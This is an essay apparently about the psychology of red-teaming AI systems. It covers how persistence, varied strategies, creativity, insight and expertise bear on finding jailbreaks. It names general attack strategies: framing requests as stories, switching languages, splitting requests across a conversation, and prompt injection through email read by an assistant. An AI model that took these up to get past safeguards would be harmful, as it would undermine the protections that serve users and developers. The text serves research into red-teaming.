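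The formula assumes that everybody makes the same number of attempts, so it doesn't establish that finding an attack is just a matter of chance. The actual numbers were very uneven. The median participant made 18 attempts across all challenges, while the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. Unevenness lowers the average chance of success, because early attempts add more to a person's chance than later ones do. If two people make 32 attempts each, the formula gives both a 47 percent chance. If one of them makes 1 of those 64 attempts and the other makes 63, their chances are 2 percent and 71 percent, which average 37 percent.

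The challenges differed just as much. The success rate per attempt was 28 percent on the easiest and 0.03 percent on the hardest. With 32 attempts at those rates, almost everyone would solve the easiest challenge and about one person in a hundred would solve the hardest. The overall rate of 1.97 percent is far from both, and it is weighted towards the hardest challenge, which alone received 55,201 attempts.

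The number of successes is also slightly misleading. There were 4,214 successful attempts but only about 3,233 solved pairings, so nearly a thousand successes presumably came from people who had already beaten the same challenge. Counting only one success per solved pairing lowers the success rate to about 1.5 percent and the prediction from 47 to 39 percent.

Other errors make the formula too pessimistic. People often stop once they have won, so a small number of attempts may reflect a quick win rather than a lack of effort. They also learn from failure, so the thirtieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The figures of 47 and 49 percent are close because errors in opposite directions roughly cancel out.

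Mulla and colleagues infer from the gap between the two success rates that persistence often helped. It surely did for some people. But people who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it, compared with 42 minutes for those who failed. Finding a good strategy early would explain that difference at least as well as persistence would.

### When variety beats repetition

The formula also leaves out the difference between Nora and Felix. If a developer has trained a model to resist a whole strategy, the attempts are no longer independent, because one failure makes failure with a reworded version more likely.

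Suppose a model is vulnerable to one strategy in ten, and that an attempt using one of those strategies works one time in five. An attempt with a randomly chosen strategy then has a 2 percent chance of success, close to the average on Crucible. Three attackers who each make 20 attempts, without learning anything along the way, would have very different prospects:

| Approach | Chance of at least one success |
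|---|---|
| 20 versions of one strategy | 10% |
| 8 strategies, two or three versions of each | 29% |
| 20 strategies, one version of each | 33% |

The first attacker's chance of success is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^20), or about 10%. There is a 90% chance that she picked a strategy that cannot work, however she words it. Few people could think of twenty strategies, but the attacker with eight gets most of the benefit of variety.

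These probabilities are invented, and real strategies do not fail independently, since one fix can block several. Still, the example shows why an attacker with no idea what will work should try different strategies before refining one. After one success, she will win more often by staying with that strategy, because each further version of it has a one in five chance of working instead of one in fifty. However, she will probably learn nothing new about the model's other weaknesses.

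### What the tests predict

Divergent thinking tests, such as listing uses for a brick or a pen, would be useful to red teams if they identified people who also have varied ideas in real work. Psychologists usually check this by comparing test scores with people's creative achievements, such as inventions, publications and prizes. Kyung Hee Kim's 2008 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.22 between divergent thinking scores and creative achievement, slightly above the 0.17 for IQ.

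A correlation of 0.22 means that test scores account for about 5 percent of the differences in achievement. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half for achievement, compared with 50 if scores were unrelated to achievement. That advantage could help an organization choosing among thousands of applicants, but it is too small for a manager to rely on when choosing between two people.

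The correlation also depends on how the test is scored. In *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?*, the same test answers correlated 0.15 with achievement when the researchers scored them by the test manual and 0.32 when judges rated their creativity. The 0.15 could easily be chance. Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern among their young adults, with a correlation of 0.26 for judged creativity and 0.17 for the number of answers. *Creativity in the Advertisement Domain* found the opposite among people who work in advertising. Fluency correlated 0.35 with their achievements, and originality did not correlate with them. Nobody can say in advance which score would matter for attacks on AI systems.

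People who score high on divergent thinking tests may also be more intelligent. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.25 between the two. If high scorers turned out to be good red-teamers, a researcher would need to check whether intelligence explained the result.

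Test scores could correlate more strongly with success at red teaming than the 0.22 found for creative careers. A career in music or science takes years and depends on training, money and luck, whereas an hour spent thinking of ways past a chatbot is much more like the test. But red teaming also involves judging replies and noticing what went wrong, and listing uses for a brick doesn't exercise those skills. Until somebody gives both tasks to the same people, the figure for careers is a poor guess but the best one available.

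### Ideas for doing harm

Red-teamers have to think of ways to cause harm, and some people may find that easier than others. David Cropley, James Kaufman and Arthur Cropley introduced the term "malevolent creativity" in a 2008 paper on terrorism and crime. It means using original ideas to harm others on purpose. Psychologists distinguish it from negative creativity, in which the harm is a side effect, as when someone finds an ingenious way to avoid office work and leaves it to colleagues. A red-teamer who reports her findings is not malevolent in this sense, but she may need the same ideas as someone who is.

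*A New Tool to Measure Malevolent Creativity* (Hao, Tang and colleagues, 2016) presents a 13-item questionnaire about how often people lie, play tricks and think of ways to hurt others. One item, about having ideas "on the margins of rules" when conventional methods fail, could almost describe jailbreaking. Among 908 people in China, scores correlated 0.50 with aggression but only 0.24 with how often people had creative ideas in everyday life. The questionnaire therefore seems to measure aggression more than creativity.

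Hao and colleagues then gave 128 other people a scenario in which a student, Wei, runs into another student, Ming, breaks Ming's computer and leaves without apologizing. Participants had to suggest ways Ming could take revenge without being discovered. Questionnaire scores predicted the number of suggestions with a standardized coefficient of 0.27 and accounted for about 7 percent of the variation.

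Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues (2020), in *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?*, used four such situations, including a neighbour who refuses to pay for help with renovations. Their 105 participants had three minutes for each. The researchers counted the ideas that were both harmful and at least moderately original, and compared the totals with other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with malevolent creativity |
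|---|---|
| Antagonism (a tendency to manipulate and deceive) | 0.42 |
| Fluency on an ordinary creativity test | 0.36 |
| Anger at the start of the session | 0.30 |

Each of the three contributed separately, so fluency alone does not explain why the angry and antagonistic participants did well. Unlike fluency, originality on the ordinary test did not noticeably carry over to plotting revenge.

Personality has looked less important in newer work. In *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity*, Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg (2026) gave the story of the dishonest neighbour to 248 American students. Past malevolent behaviour and narcissism both predicted the students' scores, but they explained only 9 percent of the variation even when combined with age, sex, other dark personality traits, confidence in solving problems and how provoked the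 students felt.

These results are not a good reason to recruit angry or manipulative people as red-teamers. The participants imagined taking revenge on someone who had wronged them, so anger had an obvious role, but red-teamers usually have no grudge against the chatbot. Fluency seems more likely to help red-teamers, because it also helps on harmless tasks.

People can also think of harmful ideas without wanting to carry them out. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025) reports that people's scores on revenge tasks correlate only 0.14 to 0.36 with how malevolently they say they behave. It also describes a comparison in which police officers at a maximum-security prison came up with significantly better malevolent ideas than the inmates did, perhaps because the officers had spent years watching what the inmates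 tried. A red-teamer might likewise gain more from studying other people's attacks than from having a criminal temperament, though no one has yet tested this on people who attack AI systems.

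## Do new attacks come from sudden insight?

Sometimes a person gets nowhere for an hour and then suddenly sees what to do, and counting ideas doesn't capture this kind of discovery. If people find attacks on AI systems this way, a tester who has run out of ideas may be close to her best one, and a manager who stops her would lose it. If attackers improve bit by bit instead, running out of ideas is a better reason to stop.

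### Getting stuck

*Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) describes the classical sequence of insight. The solver begins with whatever past experience suggests. When that fails, she reaches an impasse, where she doesn't know what to do and stops trying things. A new idea may then come to mind, and if it is the right one, she usually finishes quickly. Scientists such as Henri Poincaré described this sequence from their own discoveries. The Gestalt psychologists, a German school that studied how people perceive things as wholes, later produced it in the laboratory with simple puzzles.

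The sequence is odd, because anyone who eventually solves a puzzle must have been capable of solving it all along. The usual explanation is that the solver first pictured the problem in a way that left out the solution. To get unstuck, she has to picture it differently, which is called restructuring the problem.

In Duncker's candle problem, the solver has to use a box of tacks as a shelf. This is harder when the box is full than when it is empty, because a full box looks like only a container. Psychologists call this functional fixedness, which means that an object's usual function keeps people from seeing another use for it.

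In 2012 the psychologist Tony McCaffrey published a technique for noticing features that people overlook. The solver lists the parts of each object and asks of each part whether she can divide it further and whether her description of it implies a use. The word "wick" implies burning, but if she calls the wick a string, she may notice that it can tie things together. People trained in the technique solved 67 percent more problems than a control group. However, every problem had an overlooked feature to find, and an attacker cannot count on there being one.

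### Moving one matchstick

Stellan Ohlsson's representational change theory describes two ways of restructuring a problem. The solver can relax a constraint, which is an assumption about what the rules allow. She can also break up a chunk, which is a group of parts she is used to seeing as one thing. Knoblich and colleagues tested the theory with false equations in matchstick Roman numerals, which the solver has to make true by moving a single stick.

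In VI = VII + I, for example, moving one stick from VII to VI gives VII = VI + I. School arithmetic doesn't allow changing the numbers in a sum to correct it, so the solver has to drop that rule. She also has to see VII as a V and two separate sticks, which is easy because each part is itself a numeral. An X is harder to break up because a single slanted stick isn't a numeral. The hardest rule to drop seems to be that an equation should calculate something.

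The percentages below come from 18 German students who had five minutes for each puzzle.

| Example of the type | Solution | Main obstacle | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Changing a number | 94% |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Breaking up the X | 61% |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | Accepting an equation that calculates nothing | 61% |

If III = III + III is difficult because people follow a rule without questioning it, the difficulty should disappear when the puzzle already breaks that rule. Sixteen other students began with puzzles such as VI = III = III, in which they had to turn an equals sign into a plus. All of them succeeded. The same change made little difference to puzzles that involve breaking up an X or a V (69 percent solved them, compared with 61), so the two obstacles seem to be separate.

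Seeing one solution made the next puzzle of the same kind easy. In an earlier experiment with 20 students, the median time on puzzles like III = III + III fell from the full five minutes allowed on the first puzzle to 10 seconds on the second. But the researchers told students the answer when time ran out, which means many of those who were quick on the second puzzle had been told the trick rather than discovering it.

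### Searching for progress

In *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) defend a rival account called progress monitoring, which they first proposed with a colleague in 2001. In this account, a solver keeps choosing whichever move seems to bring her closest to the goal. She looks for new kinds of move only when none of the available ones makes enough progress.

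Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Modelling insight*, apply a test of progress to the nine-dot puzzle, in which the solver must cross off a three-by-three square of dots with four connected straight lines. A line passes the test if it crosses off at least the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. The first line needs 2.25 dots, so a line through three passes. That leaves six dots and three lines, or two dots per line, which the solver can manage with her second and third lines. The last line must then cross off two dots, but it can reach only one if she has stayed inside the square. Because she seems to be doing well almost to the end, she has little reason to try lines that run outside the square. Ormerod and Ross report in *Modelling insight as a creative domain* that only 5 percent of people solve the puzzle within ten minutes.

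Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues report that people do better on the nine-dot puzzle when the experimenter draws a first line that stays inside the square than when that line leaves it. If people only needed to drop the assumption that lines must stay inside, the line that leaves the square should help more. Their explanation is that people shown the inside line run out of satisfactory moves sooner and so start looking for a different kind. Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001) gave people hints meant to loosen the visual constraint, but hardly anyone could solve the standard puzzle afterwards.

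Ormerod and MacGregor tested both theories by giving matchstick puzzles to 133 adults. Only 12 percent solved a puzzle of the III = III + III type when all its numbers were small, but 62 percent solved it when one of the numbers was 51. The large number apparently drew their attention to where the two sides differed most, which was near the stick they needed. Representational change theory does not predict this effect. It does predict, correctly, that people will do better when the puzzle already has two equals signs. In that case, 72 percent solved the version with small numbers and 77 percent the version with large ones. What people know about arithmetic seems to make these puzzles difficult, and looking for the biggest improvement helps people solve them.

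### Is an impasse necessary?

In *Using Puzzle Video Games to Study Cognitive Processes in Human Insight*, Sarathy, Rabb and colleagues (2024) criticize older research for relying on a few special puzzles, which led to the claim that insight requires an impasse. They gave 50 people 13 short video games in which the player moves a white square to a green one. A brown wall in the way looks solid, but the white square can pass through it.

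The researchers looked closely at two players. A 29-year-old woman discovered the false wall in the second game without a long struggle, and finished the tenth in under five seconds. A 46-year-old woman did not test the wall until the tenth game, which she failed when her five minutes ran out. By then, though, she had learned how the other objects worked. She solved the eleventh game in 37 seconds, while the younger woman, who had been walking past those objects, took 169 seconds. A red-teamer with one reliable trick might miss other weaknesses in the same way.

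Two players are not enough to show that impasses are unnecessary, but other evidence suggests they are. Ormerod and Ross cite an experiment in which people reported insight about equally often, and equally strongly, whether or not they had been stuck. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the hidden benefits of hitting a mental wall* reports that participants who got past an impasse did as well as those who never felt stuck. Being stuck therefore doesn't seem necessary for having a good idea, and a tester who is stuck has no special reason to expect one.

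### Feelings of warmth

Researchers can also look for insight by asking people how close they feel to a solution. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) had people mark a line from "cold" to "hot" every 15 seconds while they worked. If a solution comes suddenly, the marks should stay near the cold end until just before it arrives.

One experiment compared classic insight puzzles with puzzles that people solve in several steps, and had usable ratings from 19 people. The other compared insight puzzles with school algebra, and had usable ratings from 39 students. In both, people's warmth rose more gradually on the ordinary problems. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the difference as a correlation, which averaged 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. The second figure means roughly that, given one algebra problem and one insight puzzle that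 the same student solved, her warmth rose more steeply on the algebra problem about 68 times in 100. If there were no difference, it would be 50.

The students were also fairly good at predicting which algebra problems they would solve, with a correlation of 0.40 between prediction and result. For insight puzzles the correlation was only 0.08, indistinguishable from guessing. If some attacks resemble insight puzzles, a manager can learn very little about whether a tester will succeed from her feeling that she is getting nowhere.

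Metcalfe and Wiebe admit they had no clear criterion for an insight problem. They also felt free to leave out puzzles that people in earlier experiments had described as a grind, which made it more likely that they would find a difference between insight and noninsight problems. Later results are mixed. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people tried to work out how 32 magic tricks were done, and warmth did not differ between the solutions they attributed to insight and the rest. Danek, Wiley and Öllinger (2016), in *Solving Classical Insight Problems Without Aha! Experience*, found that people often solve the nine-dot and matchstick puzzles without an "Aha!" experience.

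An answer that feels sudden may have taken some time to develop. Eye-movement recordings in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalic, 2019) showed that people often looked more and more at the crucial parts of a matchstick puzzle before they solved it. The sooner they began to do so, the less sudden the solution felt. So when an attacker says that a jailbreak came to her in a flash, her account is good evidence of how the discovery felt but poor evidence of how she made it.

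### Taking a break

Many people say their best ideas come after they stop working on a problem. Psychologists call such a break incubation. In *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod pooled 117 studies and found that breaks improved performance by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so the average person who took a break would do better than about 62% of those who did not. Breaks helped most on divergent thinking tasks, by about 0.65 standard deviations. They also helped more when people had worked longer beforehand, and less when the break was filled with demanding work. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, a separate meta-analysis of 52 studies, found a similar average benefit of 0.39 standard deviations, with larger effects when something in the task had misled people.

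A red-teamer who has spent a morning on one strategy is in much the same position as people misled by a task, so a walk might well help her. This would be inexpensive to test, but the researcher would have to keep her off her phone during the break, because she might read about someone else's jailbreak.

### What an attacker takes for granted

None of these experiments involved an AI system, but representational change theory is easy to apply to one. A person who wants something from a chatbot probably makes several assumptions without noticing.

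| Assumption | What dropping it amounts to |
|---|---|
| A request has to be a question | Asking for some other kind of text, such as a story |
| A request has to be in one language | Translating it or mixing languages |
| A request has to fit in one message | Spreading it over a conversation |
| The attacker has to be the user | Planting instructions in something the model will read |

Splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts resembles breaking up a chunk. Prompt injection is somewhat like the candle problem. Most people see an assistant that summarizes email as a tool for its owner, but an attacker has to notice that anyone who can email the owner can also send text to the model.

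The theory predicts that people drop narrow assumptions before wide ones. An attacker can switch languages without changing the rest of her plan, but to attack from a role other than the user's, she has to rethink the whole situation. The theory therefore implies that new attackers who haven't read about prompt injection will try translation long before they think of it.

If progress monitoring theory is right, an attacker who gets encouraging half-answers should stay with a failing strategy longer than one who gets flat refusals, just as people working on the nine-dot problem stay inside the square because their first three lines go well. A long, polite refusal with a few useful details might therefore keep attackers busy with a strategy that will never work, while a blunt refusal might lead them to look for a better one. A developer could test this by varying only the style of the refusals.

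Jailbreaking also depends less on insight than these puzzles do, because a chatbot may have dozens of weaknesses and its replies vary at random. An attacker can therefore succeed by sending much the same message again, whereas a matchstick puzzle has one solution and stays the same however often the solver fails.

Attackers' accounts of their work fit gradual search better than the classical sequence. One of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed described an hour or two of trial and error in a kind of trance, which is nearly the opposite of an impasse, since people at an impasse stop trying. Another interviewee worked through a grid of approaches. The player of *Cracking Aegis* who switched from emotional appeals to threats did so because she wasn't making progress. She may not have needed to see the problem in a new way, since threatening someone who ignores pleading is a familiar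 idea.

However, this evidence may miss sudden ideas. Ormerod and Ross cite research in which people recalled having insights while away from the problem, such as when driving or in bed. If an attacker had an idea this way and typed it in later, a researcher watching her screen would miss the moment she thought of it.

### Why a jump in the results proves little

A successful attack on an AI system usually looks sudden in the records, however the attacker found it. Each attempt either works or fails, so the log shows a series of failures and then a success. An attacker who relies on luck alone may fail dozens of times before succeeding, and someone reading her log could easily mistake her luck for sudden insight.

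Competition results are even harder to interpret. In a public contest such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the total number of successes may climb slowly for days and then rise sharply. Suppose ten people a day are beating a challenge until one of them posts a winning prompt in a group chat, and 200 others paste it in that evening. The total jumps, although those 200 successes involved no new idea. Even competitors who write their own version may have got the idea from the post, like the students who solved a matchstick puzzle in 10 seconds after someone told them the trick. An approaching deadline or a change to the target model could cause a similar jump.

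A smooth curve doesn't rule out insight either. If a hundred people each had a sudden insight, one person per day, the total would rise in a straight line. To find out what happened, the organizers would need to follow each competitor separately, check whether the winning prompts share wording, and compare the timing of the jump with that of public posts.

### A study that could decide

A better study would have people attack a model individually, without seeing one another's prompts. Careful rewording would solve some challenges, while others would require the attacker to drop an assumption. Participants would think aloud as they worked and rate how close they felt to success before sending each attempt. Software would record the time and text of every prompt.

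Talking aloud about their thoughts could disrupt people's insight if it depends on processes they cannot put into words. Kiyokawa and Dienes examine this possibility in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*. Half the attackers should therefore work in silence.

Afterwards the researchers would send every attempt to the same version of the model another fifty times. This would show how good each attempt really was, whatever happened when the attacker sent it. The possible explanations predict different results:

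| Measure | Sudden insight | Gradual search | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth before the first success | Low, then a jump | Rises steadily | No consistent pattern |
| The winning attempt | Uses a strategy new to her log | Improves on earlier attempts | Much like earlier attempts |
| Success rate on re-sending | Jumps at the winning attempt | Climbs over several attempts | Stays about the same |
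| Thinking aloud | She describes the problem differently | She describes an adjustment | She says she is trying again |

Researchers have already done parts of this study. Inie and colleagues watched attackers think aloud, and Fu and colleagues logged everything their players typed. In *Predicting Insight during Physical Reasoning*, LeGris, Lake and Gureckis combined detailed logs with ratings of insight, although their 140 players were solving physical puzzles. The players used platforms and containers to guide falling balls into a target, and sometimes got stuck when a container had to serve as a platform, much as people do with Duncker's box. After each puzzle, they reported whether they had experienced an "Aha!" moment.

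A statistical model used the players' actions, the puzzle and the player's identity to tell whether a player had reported an "Aha!", and it was right 77.6 percent of the time. Always guessing "no" would have been right 63 percent of the time. The detailed record of actions added little, since a model without it reached 76.5 percent. Some people report insight much more readily than others, so a study of attackers would need to give each person several challenges and compare that person's own attempts.

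Researchers can re-send the attempts without recruiting new participants. They could start with the saved logs of an existing game, if the model the players attacked is still available.

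## When does expertise help a problem solver, and when does it hinder?

Someone who has solved many similar problems has more ideas to draw on than a beginner, but also more habits that can get in the way. Psychologists have measured both effects, mostly by giving puzzles to students and chess players. Companies have run a rougher test by offering outsiders prizes for solving problems that their own scientists could not solve.

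### What experts know

Expert chess players can play several games at once without seeing any of the boards. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed an influential explanation in 1973. An expert sees a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, where a beginner sees two dozen separate pieces, much as people see two crossed matchsticks as a single X. People can hold only a few things in mind at a time, and a chunk counts as one thing however many pieces it contains. Chunks also remind an expert of moves and plans that went with them in earlier games, so she may have a good move in mind before calculating anything.

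Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet point out in *Inflexibility of Experts* that if this theory is right, experts should be more flexible than other people. Expert chess players notice small differences between positions that look alike to weaker players, and they know more ways to respond. But their knowledge is very specific. Players' memory for a position changed when researchers showed them its mirror image or moved part of it across the board, which suggests that they learn patterns on particular squares.

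Experts also picture problems more usefully. Wiley (1997) writes in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* that experts pick out the relevant features, infer what is missing and rule out much of what a beginner would try. In the usual example, a 1981 study by Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser, undergraduates sorted physics problems by the objects in them, such as springs and slopes, while doctoral students sorted them by the law needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy. Knowledge also improves judgment, so an expert can abandon a bad plan that a beginner would have to carry out before seeing its flaws.

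Some psychologists argue that creative work in particular depends on long preparation. John Hayes concluded in the 1980s that scientists, like people in other fields, need about ten years of focused practice to become world-class. Thomas Kuhn seems to disagree, writing in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that the people behind fundamental inventions are nearly always very young or very new to the field they change. Both could be right, because a physicist who moves into biology is new to the field but may have ten years of training. Both claims are about exceptional careers, so neither applies directly to a puzzle someone can solve in an afternoon.

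### A formula that works too well

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to imagine measuring water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a problem in which jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

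Luchins gave people five problems that they could solve with the formula B − A − 2C. He then gave them problems with a shortcut, such as one where jars A, B and C held 23, 49 and 3 units and the target was 20. The formula still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but filling A and pouring off C is much quicker, since 23 − 3 = 20.

More than 80 percent of people missed the shortcut. This was a minor failure, because they still measured the right amount of water and had no reason to look for a better method. Failures on the next problem are more worrying, because the formula no longer works. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, for example, the formula gives 42, whereas A − C gives the right answer. Bilalić and colleagues report that 64 percent of people who had practised the formula failed this problem, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

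Psychologists call getting stuck on a familiar method a mental set, or the Einstellung effect. It resembles the functional fixedness in Duncker's candle problem, where people are stuck on an object's familiar use. The water-jar experiment shows that recent success can mislead people, but its participants had solved only five arithmetic problems, so it doesn't show that years of learning can do the same.

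### What baseball fans miss

Jennifer Wiley tested the effect of knowledge people already had. She gave 24 students a version of the Remote Associates Task, in which people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with each of them. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Some puzzles were designed to mislead baseball fans. One used the words "plate", "broken" and "shot". The first two suggest "home", because the batter stands at home plate, but the word that goes with all three is "glass".

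The twelve students who knew most about baseball solved 15 percent of the misleading puzzles, in which the baseball answer was wrong, and the twelve who knew least solved 40 percent. Both groups solved half of the puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball. The experiment was small, and each student saw only five misleading puzzles, so the gap is little more than one puzzle per person. When the baseball answer was correct, the students who knew most had no advantage. They solved 38 percent of those puzzles and the other students solved 40 percent, perhaps because even the students who knew least recognized the terms. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) presents three experiments with the same kind of task.

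Bilalić and colleagues object that someone who knows a lot about baseball is not an expert on word puzzles. They object similarly to a study in which bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep rule changes, because the changes made it a different game, and the experts still played it better than the novices. This is a good objection to the claim that experts become worse at their own work, but it matters less for people who carry old knowledge into a new field, such as a computer security specialist attacking a chatbot for the first time.

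### Chess experts who stop looking

To test experts in their own field, Bilalić and colleagues showed chess players a position with two ways to win. Smothered mate, a sequence that every good player knows, took five moves, and a less familiar sequence took only three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. They then showed anyone who missed the three-move win the same position with one piece moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

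The table shows how many players found the three-move win. Skill is in standard deviations above the average rated player.

| Players | Smothered mate available | Smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (more than 5) | 100% | – |
| International masters (5) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A players (2) | – | 63% |
| Class B players (1) | – | 13% |
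| Class C players (average) | – | 0% |

The candidate masters could clearly find the short win, since they all did once the familiar one, smothered mate, was gone. While smothered mate was available, they did no better than average players who did not have it to distract them. International masters and masters likewise did about as well as players three standard deviations below them, who would have almost no chance of beating them in an ordinary game.

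Other experts did not predict this result. Twelve of them looked at both solutions and guessed, on average, that 59 percent of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

The players who missed the shorter solution searched for a median of 8 or 9 seconds, about as long as the players who found it. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet explain how players spent that time. The researchers recorded the eye movements of another group of candidate masters, who spotted smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Although these players believed they were considering alternatives, their eyes stayed mostly on the squares and pieces that smothered mate needs.

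The familiar win, smothered mate, also kept distracting players after the researchers removed it. Players who had already seen it took 78 seconds to find the short win in the changed position. Equally skilled players who began with that position took 37 seconds.

### Why the strongest players did better

The grandmasters noticed smothered mate first, like everyone else, and then found the shorter win within seconds. They may have been a little lucky, because the researchers' statistical model gives an average grandmaster only a 64 percent chance of finding it. But an average candidate master has a 1 percent chance in the model, so greater skill helps a great deal.

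Bilalić and colleagues repeated the experiment with more ordinary positions and asked players for the best move. On the four harder positions, grandmasters and international masters found it 92 percent of the time, masters 69 percent and candidate masters 35 percent. Sometimes the strongest players saw the best move before the supposedly more familiar one. On an easier fifth position, no expert settled for the familiar move, but average players did. People seem to get past a familiar solution more easily when they also know the better one well.

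Experts can also keep rejecting an idea after changed circumstances have made it good again. In a third experiment, twelve players who specialized in a particular line of play correctly rejected a standard plan because of one detail in the position. The next position kept that detail, but other changes made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters returned to the plan, but none of the other seven players did. A software tester could make the same mistake by continuing to rule out a trick that failed last year after an update has made it work.

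In chess, then, more expertise seems to correct the blind spots that expertise creates. This may not be true in newer fields. The rules of chess stay the same, and a player who studies long enough will probably come across the less familiar solution. But if nobody in a field has thought of the better solution, studying that field further cannot make it familiar.

Experts let go of an idea when they can see that it is bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved away from it. Smothered mate was harder to give up because it wins the game, and the position gives no sign that a faster win exists.

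### Getting out of the rut

Dane, in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, calls the underlying problem cognitive entrenchment, meaning that a person's mental picture of her field has become very stable. He proposes that entrenchment depends on her working environment and where she directs her attention, as well as how much she knows. If so, experts can stay flexible without knowing less.

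That is a theoretical proposal, and Wiley's later experiments suggest that trying to set expertise aside is not enough. *When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) reports that warning baseball fans not to use their baseball knowledge did not help them. Taking a break usually helps problem solvers, but here it helped only people who knew little about baseball, because a fan who comes back to the puzzle sees "plate" again and thinks of the same wrong answer. Among the remedies tried on people working alone, only giving fans hints about the solution during the break had worked.

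Wiley and Jolly then had 42 students work in pairs on ten misleading puzzles. Mixed pairs, with one fan and one non-fan, solved about eight, while pairs of two fans or two non-fans solved about six. The mixed pairs did significantly better than the pairs of non-fans, but with only seven pairs of each kind, their lead over the pairs of fans could be due to chance.

In the mixed pairs, fans and non-fans each supplied about half of the correct answers. Pairs that included a fan often said the wrong baseball answer aloud. Wiley and Jolly suggest that saying or hearing it may have helped fans realize they were stuck and move on.

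### Outsiders in research contests

A company whose experts are stuck can also ask people from other fields. The British government did this in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton advised that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, was an outsider to astronomy, but he used his expertise in clocks to solve the problem with a very accurate one.

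Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, retell this story and then test whether outsiders tend to win modern contests. They studied 166 research problems from 26 firms, which the company InnoCentive had posted online with cash prizes. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. On average, 241 people opened a problem's full description and ten submitted a solution. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and declared 49 of the problems solved.

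The researchers then surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and got 320 complete responses, including 39 from winners. They measured distance with one question about whether the problem was inside the person's field of expertise (1), at its boundary (4) or outside it (7). People who gave higher numbers were more likely to have won, after adjustment for factors such as hours worked and how familiar the problem was.

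Jeppesen and Lakhani report that the odds of winning rose 3.3 percent with each step on a seven-point scale of the problem's distance from the solver's own field. Their regression coefficients better fit an increase of 3.3 percentage points, which would be much larger. In the unadjusted data, distance and winning had a correlation of only 0.09, which implies that the average winner was about half a step further from the problem than the average loser. Winners averaged roughly 3.3 on the scale, so the typical winner was still working slightly inside her own field.

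The statistical evidence is also borderline. If distance made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 5 percent of the time. When the researchers left out the people who had worked in teams, that figure rose to 11 percent.

The outsiders who won had expertise of their own. Of the survey respondents, 65 percent had a PhD. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others, and nearly three-quarters of winners built at least partly on an existing solution. In one case, a protein crystallographer used methods common in her field to solve a toxicology problem that a laboratory could not explain even after consulting specialists. She applied expert knowledge from another field, which is different from looking at the problem with a fresh eye.

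### Who is missing from the contest data

People generally enter such a contest only if they think they have an answer. A crystallographer who saw nothing she could use in the toxicology problem would not have entered, so she would not have been surveyed. Jeppesen and Lakhani adjusted for the decision to submit, but they knew how far the problem was from a person's field only for people who submitted a solution and answered the survey. Their result therefore cannot show how well a randomly chosen outsider would do. They suspect that people whose fields are very far from a problem would do worse, and that such people mostly did not enter.

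The same difficulty affects their finding that women were more likely to win. They suggest that women may approach problems differently because the scientific establishment has often kept them at its margins. But women were also less likely to submit a solution after reading a problem, so those who did submit one may have been surer of their answers.

The problems are also selected, because a firm has no reason to offer a prize for something its own chemists can solve in a week. InnoCentive's contests therefore leave out most of the insiders' successes, and including them would probably make insiders look much better. The results support asking people from neighbouring fields once a firm's own experts have failed.

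*Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* (2016) notes some evidence that both insiders and outsiders can have creative ideas, but says the precise role of a solver's distance from the field is unclear.

### Hackers and software testers

In 2018 Daniel Votipka and colleagues compared how hackers and software testers find vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker can exploit, in ordinary software. Votipka's dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that experts and non-experts follow the same process but differ in the variety of security experiences that guide their search.

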